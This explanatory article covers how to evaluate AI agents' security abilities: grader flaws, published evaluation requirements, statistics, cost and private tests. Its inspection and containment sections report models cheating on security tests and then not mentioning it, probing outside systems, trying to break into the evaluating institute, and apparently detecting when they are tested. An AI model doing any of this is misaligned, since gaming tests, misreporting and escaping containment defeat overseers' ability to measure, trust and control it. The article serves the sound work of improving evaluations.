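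Zhu and colleagues also used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench. One of its attacks makes a database pause and uses the delay to reveal information. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log but didn't check that the database had carried it out, so an agent could pass by writing the command anywhere in its request. Fixing this and one other shortcut reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points. A poor grader can inflate an agent's attack score far more than the cheating CAISI found, so low scores are usually, but not always, the bigger problem.

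### Eight published requirements

Published advice on evaluation overlaps a good deal. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by NAAIMES, a network of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, builds on a draft by the American standards institute NIST. CAISI, a part of NIST, opened that draft for comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The network leaves the problems specific to testing agents to other documents, but it considers many of its practices suitable for agents too.

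Eight requirements for evaluation recur across this literature: a task that matches the real decision, fresh or private test material, simple baselines, a stated threat model, a full effort to draw out what the model can do, enough runs, inspection of how the model succeeded, and checks against field data.

NAAIMES asks evaluators to decide what the evaluation is for, then define the ability they want to measure, and only then choose a test. For example, a company that deletes suspicious files automatically needs very few false alarms, while one that sends them to analysts can accept more, so the two should not choose a detector by the same score. The network also warns that automatic grading leads evaluators to favour abilities that are easy to score by machine. Security tests that count only crashes, for instance, miss logic bugs.

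To keep test material fresh, Bean and colleagues recommend checking whether test items have leaked and holding some back for later use. NIST has begun a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It will start with models that process images as well as text, so it does not yet provide such tests for security tasks.

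In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, a shorter version of their 2022 review, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) recommend comparing a new detector with simple baselines, including existing methods that involve no learning. A needlessly complex model takes more resources to run and has a larger attack surface, which is a reason to prefer a simple rule that performs equally well. For agents, the equivalent baseline is the do-nothing program that Zhu and colleagues ran on τ-bench.

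Arp and colleagues also want the threat model to include attacks on the learned model itself, at every stage from training to use. Threat models have a different use in tests of what an agent can attack. Many of these tests measure a skill that is only related to the danger, and NAAIMES advises evaluators to use threat models and expert knowledge to show the connection. For example, a high score on hacking puzzles is evidence about break-ins only if someone can explain which attackers lack that skill now and what they would do with it.

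For full elicitation, NAAIMES recommends adjusting prompts and settings such as reasoning effort on items that don't count toward the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Security tests are often too small to split this way. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, which would leave about 8 to 12 for the final score, and a range with only one network can't be split at all. Evaluators then risk inflating the score if they tune on the items they report, or underestimating the model if they don't tune.

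A test needs enough items and several attempts at each. NAAIMES recommends power analysis, which calculates how large a test must be to detect a given difference. Suppose two models have true success rates of 50% and 60%. A test needs nearly 400 independent tasks for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, or somewhat fewer if both models attempt the same tasks. Few realistic security tests have close to that many tasks. Better statistics can help a little. NIST analyzed results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that statistical models that account for variation between questions often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

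### Inspecting successes and checking them in the field

Evaluators also need to find out how a model succeeded. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked had tried to cheat on its security tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system outside the task. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check, because they often failed to mention the attempt and described it as wrong less than half the time. However, the institute reads the records of its published tests by hand and knows of no case in which cheating raised a score it reported.

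Reading a few records is not enough to catch rare cheating, as CAISI warns. If 4.8% of runs contain a dishonest success, a reviewer who reads 20 records chosen at random has a 0.952²⁰ ≈ 37% chance of seeing none. If only 0.3% do, the chance of seeing none is still about 55% after 200 records. CAISI suggests using AI tools to search all the records, and NAAIMES adds that people should check a sample of the tools' verdicts.

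The same records can show that a score is too low. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 of them and found refusals and faulty use of tools, either of which can hide an ability the model has. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes how to build a scanner that finds refusals. Such analysis works only if the software saved enough of the run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that the most common obstacle is missing instructions, actions or outcomes.

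The last requirement is to compare test results with what happens in use. Arp and colleagues ask for tests in a realistic setting when possible, but Bean and colleagues found that only 31.2% of benchmark papers made any comparison with a more realistic setting. Curl's record of confirmed and false reports is a rare example of field data that includes failures.

NAAIMES lists as a threat to validity the possibility that models behave differently when they detect a test. If they do, field data matter more. Detecting a test may not be hard. AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment on its research platform, and despite countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name.

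### Cost

All this may be too expensive for most organisations, but computing is often not the main expense. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average of about $10 per attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, and less than $60 for the most expensive attempt. At that average, ten attempts at each of 71 puzzles would cost about $7,100. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy cost roughly $2,000, going by the median, while building the network took five months. Skilled people also have to read the records after the runs.

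The cost does rise steeply for difficult tasks. In the institute's tests, each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size took twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

Kapoor and colleagues reply that evaluators need large samples only to measure average performance. A few expensive attempts may be enough to find out whether a model can do something at all. They had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which it did with one avoidable human intervention. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 was spent on developing the app and nearly all the rest on checking repeatedly whether Apple had approved it. A single success is good evidence that the task is possible but little evidence of how often the agent would succeed.

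AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's evaluation institute, INESIA, suggests starting with quick tests and going further only where the results could change a decision. This is sensible for many purposes, but a poor result from a quick test is not a safe reason to stop testing an agent. For example, no model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but until such predictions work, evaluators of dangerous abilities will have to pay for at least some long runs.

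### Private tests and reproducibility

Requiring private test material conflicts with the scientific rule that others should be able to repeat an experiment. Anyone can repeat a public test, but developers can also train on it, knowingly or not. With a private test, outsiders have to trust the evaluator.

They also lose the chance to find mistakes in the test. The ten benchmarks in which Zhu and colleagues found many faults were all open to inspection. If SWE-Lancer had been private, its developers might never have learned that an agent could overwrite the test files. A private test also may not stay private, because whoever runs the model receives every question. NAAIMES notes that providers differ in what data they keep.

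As a compromise, Bean and colleagues suggest keeping only part of a test private. If evaluators choose that part at random, a much higher score on the public part suggests leakage, and outsiders can still check the public items for faults. Canada's AI safety institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their purpose and method but withhold dangerous details and items that could leak. Readers can then judge the test's design, but not whether the grader worked.

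An independent party can check the grader if the evaluator gives them access to it. Independent evaluators also need access to the models. Kapoor and colleagues want developers to let them test models before release and to protect them from legal action for breaking the usual terms of service. AISI already tests models with some safety filters off, which an ordinary customer cannot do. This answers part of the objection, because a body that doesn't sell the model can confirm or contradict the company's own results. However, the public still can't repeat the test, and the access depends on the developer. For instance, AISI could not see the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 when it studied cheating. AISI also warns that pressure to keep up with fast releases may leave outside evaluators too little time to verify their results.

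Privileged access also creates a danger, so a test that gives a model the freedom of a real attacker needs much stronger containment than a set of questions does. In one of AISI's tests, a mistake made the task impossible, and the model responded by running code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems. It did no damage. In a more serious case, agents with access to the open internet acted against real people and organisations. The institute began to investigate after its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI has since tightened its security.

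### Tests that models soon solve

Models can also solve new tests within months, as they did with ExploitBench and Zero Energy. Kapoor and colleagues list five well-known benchmarks from several fields that needed successors within two years.

A solved test can no longer rank the best models, but its result still holds. For example, evaluators don't need a harder network to establish that the Astra models can take over Zero Energy under the conditions of that test. They can also learn more from a test by measuring how reliably and cheaply a model succeeds, as AISI now does.

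Bean and colleagues mention tests that generate new tasks automatically. These tests address leaked answers but not necessarily saturation, since a model that has mastered one kind of task will probably solve new tasks of the same kind.

Kapoor and colleagues would instead add a small number of long, real tasks, such as the App Store experiment, and have experts study closely what the agent did. They call these open-world evaluations and acknowledge their serious drawbacks. People may help the agent past irrelevant obstacles, which can make it unclear who did the work. Chance differences between runs can be larger than the differences between models, so the results don't rank models reliably. The internet also changes, so the same task is a different test a year later. In security, evaluators also can't let an agent attack a real company without its permission.
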